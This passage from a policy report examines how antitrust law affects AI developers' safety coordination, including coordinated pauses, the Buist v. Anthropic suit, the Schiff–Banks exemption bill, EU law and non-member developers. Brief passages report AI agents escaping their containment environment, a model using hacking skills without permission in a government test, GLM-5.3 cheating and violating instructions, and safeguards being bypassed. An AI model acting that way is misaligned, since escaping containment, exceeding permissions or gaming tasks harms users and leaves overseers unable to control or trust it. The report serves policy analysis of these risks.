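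Even under the rule of reason, a safety defence could fail, as it did in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society barred its members from competing for work on price, arguing that low bids would lead to poor engineering and endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". It reasoned that Congress had decided competition was good for the public, so an industry could not defend itself by arguing that competition was too dangerous in its own case.

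The argument for slowing AI is uncomfortably similar, because it also rests on the claim that competition leads companies to skimp on safety. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to AI developers, since the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on people who are not their customers. But a collapsing bridge can also kill people who never hired the engineer, so the difference is mostly one of scale. A more promising approach is to restrict competition no more than necessary. The engineers could have agreed on minimum design standards and still competed on price. AI developers could likewise agree on the tests that a model must pass and still compete to pass them first.

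### From sharing information to limiting pace

The legal risk depends heavily on which of the four levels of coordination companies choose.

**Sharing information.** A warning that a contractor's sandbox is faulty, or that a type of training task rewards cheating, has little to do with prices or output. If anyone challenged it, a court would probably apply the rule of reason, and the companies would have a good defence. The danger comes from commercial details that competitors might include. Suppose OpenAI tells Anthropic that it has found a fault and will delay its next model until March to fix it. Anthropic needs to know about the fault, but it also learns from the date that it can take until March to finish its own model. Companies can reduce this risk by reporting the fault and leaving out the schedule.

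**Common standards.** The National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993, as amended in 2004, requires courts to judge the standards work of qualifying organisations under the rule of reason. An organisation that notifies the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can also limit any damages to the actual loss, rather than the usual three times that amount.

SAFA might not qualify if its three founders kept control, because the law requires openness, a balance of interests and an appeals process. The protection covers only the organisation, not the companies that take part. The founders would take a bigger risk if they used the standards to exclude competitors, for instance by agreeing not to do business with any cloud provider that served an unaccredited developer.

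**Testing one another's models.** Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, thinks cross-testing is unlikely to raise serious antitrust concerns. Even so, Anthropic and OpenAI tested only each other's released models in 2025. Felstead suggests they may have feared that testing unreleased ones would bring more legal scrutiny. An unreleased model can show a competitor what the company will soon be selling. Having an outside auditor do the testing avoids most of this problem.

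**Limiting pace.** A company that slows down on its own doesn't violate section 1, because it has made no agreement. OpenAI's pause after the Hugging Face attack and Anthropic's six-week delay in November are therefore easy to defend. Courts have also refused to infer an illegal agreement just because competitors behave alike. An explicit promise between companies to slow down is much riskier legally.

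The promise in OpenAI's charter to help a competitor that is close to building artificial general intelligence shows how easily a company can go from acting alone to making an agreement with a rival. OpenAI would be acting alone if it only stopped competing. But it also promised to assist the other project and to work out the details in "case-by-case agreements". The competitor would presumably have to consent, and a court might then treat the arrangement as an agreement between rivals to limit what they sell. OpenAI has never had to carry out the promise, and its charter doesn't define the conditions precisely enough to tell when it would have to.

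### Alaga and Schuett's coordinated pause

Alaga and Schuett published their plan for a joint pause in 2023. As Felstead summarises it, the plan has five steps:

1. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. When a model fails, its developer stops training it. The developer also stops developing and deploying similar models, and doesn't publish related research.
3. The other developers learn of the failure and do the same with their own similar models.
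4. Researchers study the dangerous capability, and the developers put adequate safeguards in place.
5. The developers resume work only once they have reached defined safety thresholds.

Suppose a test shows that a Google model can break out of every standard sandbox. Google stops work on it, and OpenAI and Anthropic stop work on comparable models, even if theirs haven't failed the test yet. The companies then build a stronger sandbox and start again. This plan would help with unintended behaviour only indirectly, because a test of what a model can do may not show what it tends to do. The companies could add tests of behaviour to the first step without changing the other steps.

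Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the plan, with very different legal risks.

| Version | Why a developer would pause | Risk under section 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **Voluntary pausing** | Public pressure, with no commitment to pause | Low, provided the companies have no agreement, even an unspoken one |
| **Pausing agreement** | A contract with its competitors to have models tested, report failures and pause | High; a court could treat it as an output limit that is illegal per se |
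| **Mutual auditor** | A separate contract with an auditor that all the developers use, which tells each one when to pause | Lower than for a direct agreement, but still considerable |
| **Pausing requirement** | A law or regulation | None for a company that stops because the law requires it |

Using the mutual auditor could still raise competition concerns, even though no developer signs an agreement with a competitor. Each developer promises to stop when a competitor's model fails, so one company's test result reduces what another sells. Rivals can also collude through a shared partner without speaking to one another. The developers would have a better chance of rule-of-reason treatment if the auditor were independent and its tests left little room for discretion.

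In his June 2026 article, Felstead identifies a harder problem with any version that commits companies to pause. An effective pause needs firm commitments, a duty to notify the others, a way to verify compliance, and consequences for cheating. A plaintiff would use these same features to prove that competitors had made an agreement and what its terms were. For example, an inspection report that revealed cheating would be excellent evidence of the agreement.

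Companies could reduce the legal risk by keeping their understanding vague, but then nobody could tell whether one of them had broken it. A safer approach, though even public statements can lead to a lawsuit, is for each company to publish its own conditional policy and keep the right to change it. Anthropic does this when it promises, under certain conditions, to match its competitors' reduction of risk.

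### Buist v. Anthropic

On 18 September 2026 four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's AI company, also known as xAI) in a federal court in northern California. The plaintiffs pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini and want to represent other paying subscribers across the country. Stan reports that they allege the companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, in breach of section 1. They want triple damages, an injunction and a jury trial.

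The alleged agreement began with the essay Amodei published on 12 September, which called for companies to slow down together. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly agreed with it the same day. The complaint treats the essay as an offer and the replies as acceptance. It describes the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public".

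The plaintiffs also present a sequence of executives' statements about antitrust law as proof that the companies knew they were coordinating and went ahead anyway. Amodei wrote that the government would need to issue a "narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations. Two days later, Altman said that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption before starting work. The next day, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, confirmed that joint work with Anthropic and Google DeepMind had begun some weeks earlier.

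The complaint does not allege that the companies' safety concerns are fake. This may not weaken the case much, because sincere motives don't excuse an agreement that is illegal per se. But the plaintiffs face several other difficulties:

- **The terms of the agreement are unclear.** Saying that everyone should slow down is different from promising to do so by a particular amount. In November OpenAI was still proposing shared thresholds without specifying the first one, which suggests that the companies had not settled on a limit in September.
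- **The joint work may have been about something else.** OpenAI's confirmation in mid-September appears to refer to the planned standards body, and its founders could write testing standards without agreeing to slow down.
- **The harm is hard to show.** The plaintiffs sued six days after the essay appeared. They would have to prove that their subscriptions became less valuable because of an agreement, and not because a company had delayed a model for its own reasons.
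- **The evidence is all public.** The complaint cites executives' statements and press reports, with no internal documents or confidential witnesses. This could change if the case reaches the stage at which the companies must hand over their records.

The plaintiffs don't object to companies asking Congress, the White House or an agency for regulation, or even for an antitrust exemption. But they use Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence against Anthropic, so a cautious lawyer might conclude that it is safer not to ask for permission in public.

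The defendants could owe a lot of money if they lost, even if the plaintiffs' chances are poor. Suppose a court found that a slowdown had reduced the value of a $20 monthly subscription by 5% for a year, and that 20 million Americans had paid for one. The loss would be $12 each, or $240 million, and triple damages would come to $720 million. The plaintiffs could generally collect the full amount from any one defendant. There appears to be no ruling in the case as of early December 2026.

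### How much does the law already hold companies back?

Fear of antitrust law has probably prevented some cooperation, but it is hard to say how much. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* gives an example from efforts to stop unauthorised distillation. Chris Meserole, executive director of the Frontier Model Forum, testified that its members had been careful even in discussing how to detect such copying, and had "not had a conversation about how to counter it" because of antitrust concerns. If lawyers are that nervous about companies defending themselves against Chinese competitors, they would probably be nervous about a joint pause too.

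The article was written by members of an organisation that drafted an early version of the exemption the article supports and advised on the current bill, so they have an interest in the dispute. The article also acknowledges that competitive pressure and personal rivalries limit cooperation. The Forum's exchanges and the cross-tests of 2025 went ahead without an exemption, so a company that blames antitrust law for its failure to share a simple safety warning may have other reasons.

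Federal agencies made the uncertainty worse in December 2024, when the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their guidelines on cooperation between competitors without replacing them. The guidelines, issued in 2000, included "safety zones" for agreements that the agencies would normally leave alone, such as joint research when at least three other independent research efforts could substitute for it. The leading AI developers would probably not have qualified, because so few comparable efforts exist, but they could still have learned from the guidelines how the agencies would analyse an agreement.

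On 23 February 2026 the two agencies opened a joint public inquiry into new guidance. According to ProMarket, they asked specifically about emerging technologies and data sharing. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, asked in its submission for guidance on AI safety and security. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, argued that collaboration in AI can help competition. The agencies had issued no guidance on AI security by August, and antitrust experts were still asking for some in November.

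Companies already have several ways to reduce their legal risk:

- **A business review letter.** Companies describe a plan to the Justice Department, which can reply that it doesn't intend to sue, that it will sue, or that it won't state its intentions. The reply isn't binding, and the process often takes months. The FTC offers similar advisory opinions.
- **A registered research venture.** The 1993 law also gives joint research the protection of the rule of reason. It could cover the design of tests and the exchange of technical results, but it requires a contract and excludes agreements that restrict output.
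- **A defence agreement.** Under the Defense Production Act, the president can have companies make voluntary agreements to support national defence. Companies that take part may then have a defence against antitrust claims. This would need a willing president.

Evan Miller, a lawyer at V&E, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that these companies can do more safety work together than the debate over a waiver suggests. He writes that existing avenues offer different degrees of protection and oversight. His argument is persuasive for shared tests and incident reports, but less reassuring for a pause, because even a favourable letter from the Justice Department wouldn't stop private plaintiffs or state attorneys general from suing.

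### The request for an exemption

AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow development together, according to Law360. The exemption would go well beyond the narrow waiver for safety conversations that Amodei described in September. The Trump administration's "moat-digging" reply in October suggests the companies can't expect much help from the White House, although Trump officials had told them to agree on standards among themselves.

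On 23 July, Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced a bill to protect cooperation on AI security. *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026), from Banks's office, presents it mainly as a defence against Chinese espionage and includes an endorsement from Google. The text of the bill, the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), is much broader. It covers AI that substantially reduces people's ability to monitor, control or shut it down, including through deceptive or unauthorised activity, and AI that improves itself in a way that creates such a risk.

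The attack on Hugging Face would probably qualify, because OpenAI's agents escaped the environment that was supposed to contain them, but a model that flattered its users would not. For qualifying risks, the bill would let companies share information and assistance in good faith. It would also let them agree to delay or limit the development, training, testing or release of AI, as long as they first sent the Justice Department a written notice describing the specific risk and the scope of the restriction.

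Several conditions would limit the exemption. Reducing the risk would have to be the companies' exclusive purpose, with no more than an "insubstantial part" of the action serving any other, and the companies would have to prove this if sued. A developer that also wanted a pause because it lacked computing power could therefore lose its protection. The attorney general could ask a court to stop even a sincere pause by showing that it was reasonably likely to increase the overall risk, for example by letting a Chinese developer take the lead.

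The bill also has weaknesses. Companies would have to notify the Justice Department of a pause but would not need its approval, and the bill sets no maximum length for a pause. The department would have to keep the notice secret, so the public might not know that the leading developers had agreed to stop work or why. The ban on using the exemption for price-fixing, market division or boycotts covers only the part on sharing information. A pause agreement used for those ends would probably fail the test of exclusive purpose, but applying the ban to both parts would be safer.

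AIP's tracker of science legislation records only the introduction of the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026 (AIP, 2026). Gold (2026) reported in September that senators had also tried to add an AI antitrust exemption to the annual defence bill.

### Is an exemption necessary?

In November 2026 the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked a group of antitrust experts whether competitors who slow AI development for safety need special protection. Most opposed a formal exemption but wanted guidance from the agencies. One thought a standards organisation could deal with safety concerns under current law. Another thought the American tradition of disfavouring exemptions should apply to AI too. This expert thought the government should regulate AI in advance because the major developers had shown they lacked the right incentives.

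At least one contributor would accept either an exemption or guidance for explicit coordination, and feared a "slippery slope" without one. Another expert questioned whether current law can weigh safety against lost competition. The Supreme Court arguably ruled out that balancing in the engineers' case, and allowing it could lead companies to justify restraints with whatever social goal was popular at the time. This expert still preferred guidance to a statute, because agencies can change guidance more easily when the technology changes.

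The experts' answers did not distinguish between levels of cooperation, and the best answer probably depends on the level. Clear guidance would remove much of the fear around sharing information about incidents, running common tests and writing standards, since these are probably lawful already. Cybersecurity is a useful precedent. The agencies announced in 2014 that antitrust law should not block legitimate sharing of information about cyber threats, but companies were still uncertain, so Congress passed an explicit exemption the following year.

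Guidance is a much weaker solution for a joint pause. It can't protect companies from private lawsuits, and a new administration can withdraw it. For legal certainty, developers would need Congress to permit or require a pause. Felstead considers legislation the cleanest solution, but the least likely in the near term. Requiring a pause would have an advantage over permitting one, because it would also bind developers that didn't want to join.

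Felstead also proposes a more limited change to the 1993 research law. Congress could let companies agree to restrict output in response to a specific danger, such as a newly discovered vulnerability, through a process that is transparent, temporary and open to review. This would avoid the secrecy of the Schiff–Banks bill and make it harder for companies to disguise a long-term market agreement as a safety measure.

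### European law

An American exemption would not protect developers from European Union competition law. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition, and lists as examples those that "limit or control production, markets, technical development, or investment". A joint pause fits that description closely. If the agreement affects competition in the EU, the European Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover, wherever the company is based.

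In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel emissions beyond what the law required. Unlike the carmakers, who agreed to limit an improvement, AI developers would be agreeing to make their products safer. But the case shows that European law can apply to an agreement about technical development even if it doesn't fix prices.

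European law has an explicit exception, and companies can rely on it without asking permission first. They must show that their agreement improves products or promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts competition no more than necessary and leaves substantial competition in the market. The Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors allow companies to count benefits to society, such as cleaner air, if the product's customers largely overlap with the people who benefit. AI developers have so many users that they could make this argument more easily than most industries. They would still need evidence that a pause made models safer, and that common tests or individual delays would not have been enough.

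## Developers outside the agreement

Even a lawful agreement binds only the companies that sign it. The case for cooperation depends on the assumption that a few signatories would cover most frontier models. In late 2026, this was roughly true of American closed models but much less true of Chinese and open-weight models.

### Who would be left out

The three companies planning SAFA also belong to the Frontier Model Forum and signed the White House accord. No other developer takes part in all three initiatives.

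| Developer | Planned founder of SAFA | Frontier Model Forum | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, OpenAI, Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | No | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon, Microsoft | No | Yes | No |
| xAI | No | No | Yes |
| Moonshot AI, Z.ai, DeepSeek, Alibaba (China) | No | No | No |
| Mistral (France), Cohere (Canada) | No | No | No |

Some of these outsiders are close to the frontier. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmarks into one capability index, gave Meta's Muse Spark 155 points in April 2026, compared with 156 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 158 for GPT-5.5. Those differences are smaller than the uncertainty in the scores.

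Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro did even better at its launch in October. The testing company Artificial Analysis scored it at 55, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, both at 53 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). A three-company body would have left out Moonshot, even though its model had just outscored leading models from two of the members.

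The newsletter Interconnects counted four substantive providers of closed models in 2025 and found the market for open-weight models far more crowded. An agreement that included most open-weight developers would need many more signatories, including several companies in China.

### How far behind the outsiders are

On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best publicly available closed model. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) took each open-weight model's score on an Artificial Analysis index and found the first day a public closed model had scored at least as high. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

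The lag grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open-weight model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. Moonshot had been selling access to the model since 23 October, when the lag was 52 days. The 52-day figure is the most relevant to a limit on pace, because the limit would concern what a developer can build, not when it publishes the weights. But Raschka's method leaves out models that the leading companies have not released, so their true lead is probably longer.

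The gap is wider in cybersecurity. On Epoch AI's separate index of hacking ability, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model in October, with a score of 160 (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). That score falls between those of GPT-5.4 (157, released in March) and GPT-5.5 (162, released in April), so GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind, although some of the scores rest on only a few tests. The best closed models had reached 171.

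*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AISI, put open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier in July, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found in December that the gap had broadly held. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which anyone can download, matched Mythos 5, which dates from June, on three simulated networks. Its similar hacking skills don't show whether it would also use them without permission, as Mythos 5 did in AISI's July test.

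The measured gap also depends on the benchmark. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found that open models trailed closed ones by four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten months on private ones. One likely reason is that developers can tune a model to questions they have seen. Epoch AI calculated that Chinese models, open or closed, have lagged by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months.

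### What a six-month slowdown would do

Suppose all developers normally progress at the same rate. The leaders then slow down for six months, while outsiders try to keep their usual pace. The outcome depends on the size of the initial lead and on how much of the outsiders' progress comes from distillation, or training on a stronger model's outputs. The table shows who is ahead after the six months, and by how many months of normal progress.

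| How outsiders progress | Leaders stop, 3 months ahead at the start | Leaders stop, 6.5 months ahead at the start | Leaders halve their pace, 3 months ahead at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| By their own work | Outsiders by 3 | Leaders by 0.5 | Level |
| Half by copying, which continues | Outsiders by 1.5 | Leaders by 0.5 | Level |
| Half by copying, which the leaders block | Level | Leaders by 3.5 | Leaders by 3 |

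If the leaders slow down but keep selling their models, outsiders who copy them can catch up just as fast, because they still have something better to copy. The outsiders slow down only after drawing level. To keep their lead while slowing down, the leaders would also have to stop the copying. They could do this with better detection or, as Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) suggests, by keeping their most powerful models for themselves or selected customers.

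Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent rejected a pause, saying "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause" (quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*). The first column supports him if Chinese developers can keep up their pace without copying the leaders. But the leaders could slow down by half instead of pausing. A three-month lead would then last six months, or indefinitely if half of the outsiders' progress came from copying and the leaders managed to block it. Three companies would struggle to provide the year or two of extra alignment work that Amodei wants unless they blocked the copying or got more developers to join.

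The calculation probably overestimates the outsiders. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined. The leading developers may also use their best models to speed up their own research, though a serious slowdown would have to restrict that too.

### How much do outsiders depend on copying?

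A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap (*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, AsiaOne, 2026). Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed in the same report, and also credited advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents, and found that distillation had spread from academic experiments into mainstream industrial use. In one early case, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 examples in two languages to train one of Alibaba's models. The documents can't show how far behind Chinese models would be without distillation.

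Epoch AI tentatively estimated that distillation could make a developer's computing power go several times further. That would narrow a tenfold disadvantage but not close it. A student model also tends to fall short of its teacher. When DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-parameter model on the outputs of its R1 model, the student scored 62% on a test of graduate-level science, compared with R1's 72%. A student with 1.5 billion parameters scored 34%. Developers still need their own large-scale reinforcement learning to get reliable reasoning across many kinds of task.

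Events in autumn 2026 were a rough test of whether Chinese developers depended on copying. Anthropic strengthened its defences against distillation, and for about two months Chinese developers released little that attracted attention. Many people took this as proof that they did depend on it. *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026), a commentary on a Chinese news site, presents Kimi K3.1 Pro as the counterexample, because Moonshot improved its model despite the new defences. Moonshot attributes the strength of the earlier K3 mainly to its own architecture.

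Neither inference is very strong. Companies could simply have had no models ready during the two quiet months. K3.1 Pro uses the same base as K3 with more training on top (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*), so Moonshot could have used material collected before the defences improved. Copying probably helps outsiders substantially, but the leaders would be unwise to plan a long slowdown on the assumption that outsiders can't progress without it.

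### Safety measures that work with few members

A better test or a warning about a failure is useful even if only three companies use it. Suppose the founders' models do 60% of all agent work, all models cause incidents at the same rate, and a shared test lets the founders prevent 30% of their own. The total number of incidents falls by 18%, even if outsiders change nothing.

The benefit shrinks if precautions push users towards less careful developers. If outsiders' models cause incidents twice as often, the same test reduces total incidents by 13%, but by only about 4% if a sixth of the founders' work moves to outsiders. A safety test alone would probably not drive away that many customers, who already have bigger reasons to switch, such as price. At launch, Kimi K3.1 Pro cost half as much to use as Claude Opus 5.5.

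Outsiders' models also show unintended behaviour. Irregular, the contractor whose test environments contributed to three companies' break-ins, examined GLM-5.3. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that the model violated instructions as well as cheating. Such faults can affect more than the developer's own customers, because prominent American developers now build products on Chinese open-weight models, according to Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*. SAFA's members might therefore want to warn many companies outside the agreement about a fault in GLM-5.3.

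The benefit of restricting a dangerous model is more temporary. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's researchers found that GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks by itself, as Mythos Preview could about five months earlier. Simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, GLM's developer, but CAISI, the US government's testing center, had also found that the earlier GLM-5.2 would help develop cyberattacks. Z.ai had signed the Seoul commitments in 2024 under its old name, Zhipu AI, so signing was evidently not enough to produce strong safeguards.

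Some outsiders take precautions without joining an agreement. Moonshot reported that it had measured Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to write working exploits and deliberately reduced it before publishing the weights. The reduction had limits, since the model still matched Mythos 5 in AISI's tests. But Moonshot's decision suggests that developers may adopt a practice because it is useful or because others expect it, and publishing a test gives outsiders the chance to use it.

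### What would compliance cost?

Some developers may stay outside the agreement because they can't afford to join. 李 reports worries that SAFA could make it hard for developers of open-weight models to take part in setting standards. SAFA would write the criteria for which models need evaluation, so its founders would have a large say in which developers bear the cost of it.

Running tests is fairly cheap. AISI's simulated attack on a company network cost roughly $85 per run for Claude Opus 4.6 and $46 for GLM-5.2, and AISI ran it ten times on each, for a total of less than $1,000 per model. Skilled people cost far more. Apollo Research's work at OpenAI involves six people for four months, or two person-years. At an assumed $400,000 per person-year, that would cost $800,000, which is 0.16% of annual revenue for a company earning $500 million but 8% for one earning $10 million. The developer's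 own staff would also have to prepare records and answer questions, and a shortage of assessors could delay a small company's release.

Exempting some developers would reduce these costs, but each way of choosing them has a weakness:

- **Revenue** is easy to check and protects start-ups. But it can exempt a company that earns little and has a very capable model.
- **Computing power** is available as a measure before a model is finished, but it is a poor guide to ability. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 4 and Moonshot about 5.8 × 10²⁴ for Kimi K2.5, which came out six months later and scored slightly higher. A threshold of 10²⁶, which California uses to define a frontier model, would have caught Grok 4 and missed Kimi K2.5. It would also have missed GPT-5, at an estimated 6.6 × 10²⁵. The estimates for Grok 4 and GPT-5 are speculative.
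- **Capability** is closest to the actual risk, but somebody has to test a model to find out whether the rules apply to it.

A capability threshold seems to be the best option if a public institute or standards body pays for the first test. The tester doesn't need the developer's permission for open-weight models, and AISI and CAISI already test Chinese models this way. Only models that reached the threshold would need a full assessment. The threshold should be a fixed level of ability, because a model that can break into a company's network is still dangerous after more capable models appear.

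A levy on developers' revenue could then fund the assessments. At a rate of 0.1%, a company with annual revenue of $65 billion would pay $65 million, enough for about 80 assessments at $800,000 each. Large developers would pay for checks on their smaller competitors, so an independent body would have to choose the assessors.

### State laws that reach non-members

Some American states regulate large developers whether or not they have joined an industry body. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers, a financial news site, reported in November 2026 that it will apply to large frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and could be fined up to $1 million for a first violation. California's law already requires large developers to publish frameworks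 and report incidents within 15 days.

An Illinois law that also takes effect at the start of 2027 goes further. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. Meta and Amazon earn far more than $500 million, so neither could avoid duties like New York's by staying out of SAFA. These laws could also make joining more attractive, since a company that must pay for an audit anyway gives up less by accepting a common standard for it.

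The penalties are small for the largest developers. At $65 billion a year, Anthropic would earn $1 million in about eight minutes. The duties to publish frameworks and report incidents also don't limit how fast a company develops its models.

OpenAI has resisted some state rules of this kind. New York state legislator Alex Bores accused it of trying to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory third-party audits in states including Massachusetts, according to Axios. OpenAI told Axios it was working on safeguards that governments had not yet required. But unlike a state law, its voluntary safeguards could not bind Meta or xAI.

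State laws are much harder to enforce against Chinese developers. A state could try to fine Moonshot for selling American customers access to its models, but it would struggle to collect if the company had no American assets. It could not make Moonshot open its training records in China or recall weights that people had already downloaded.
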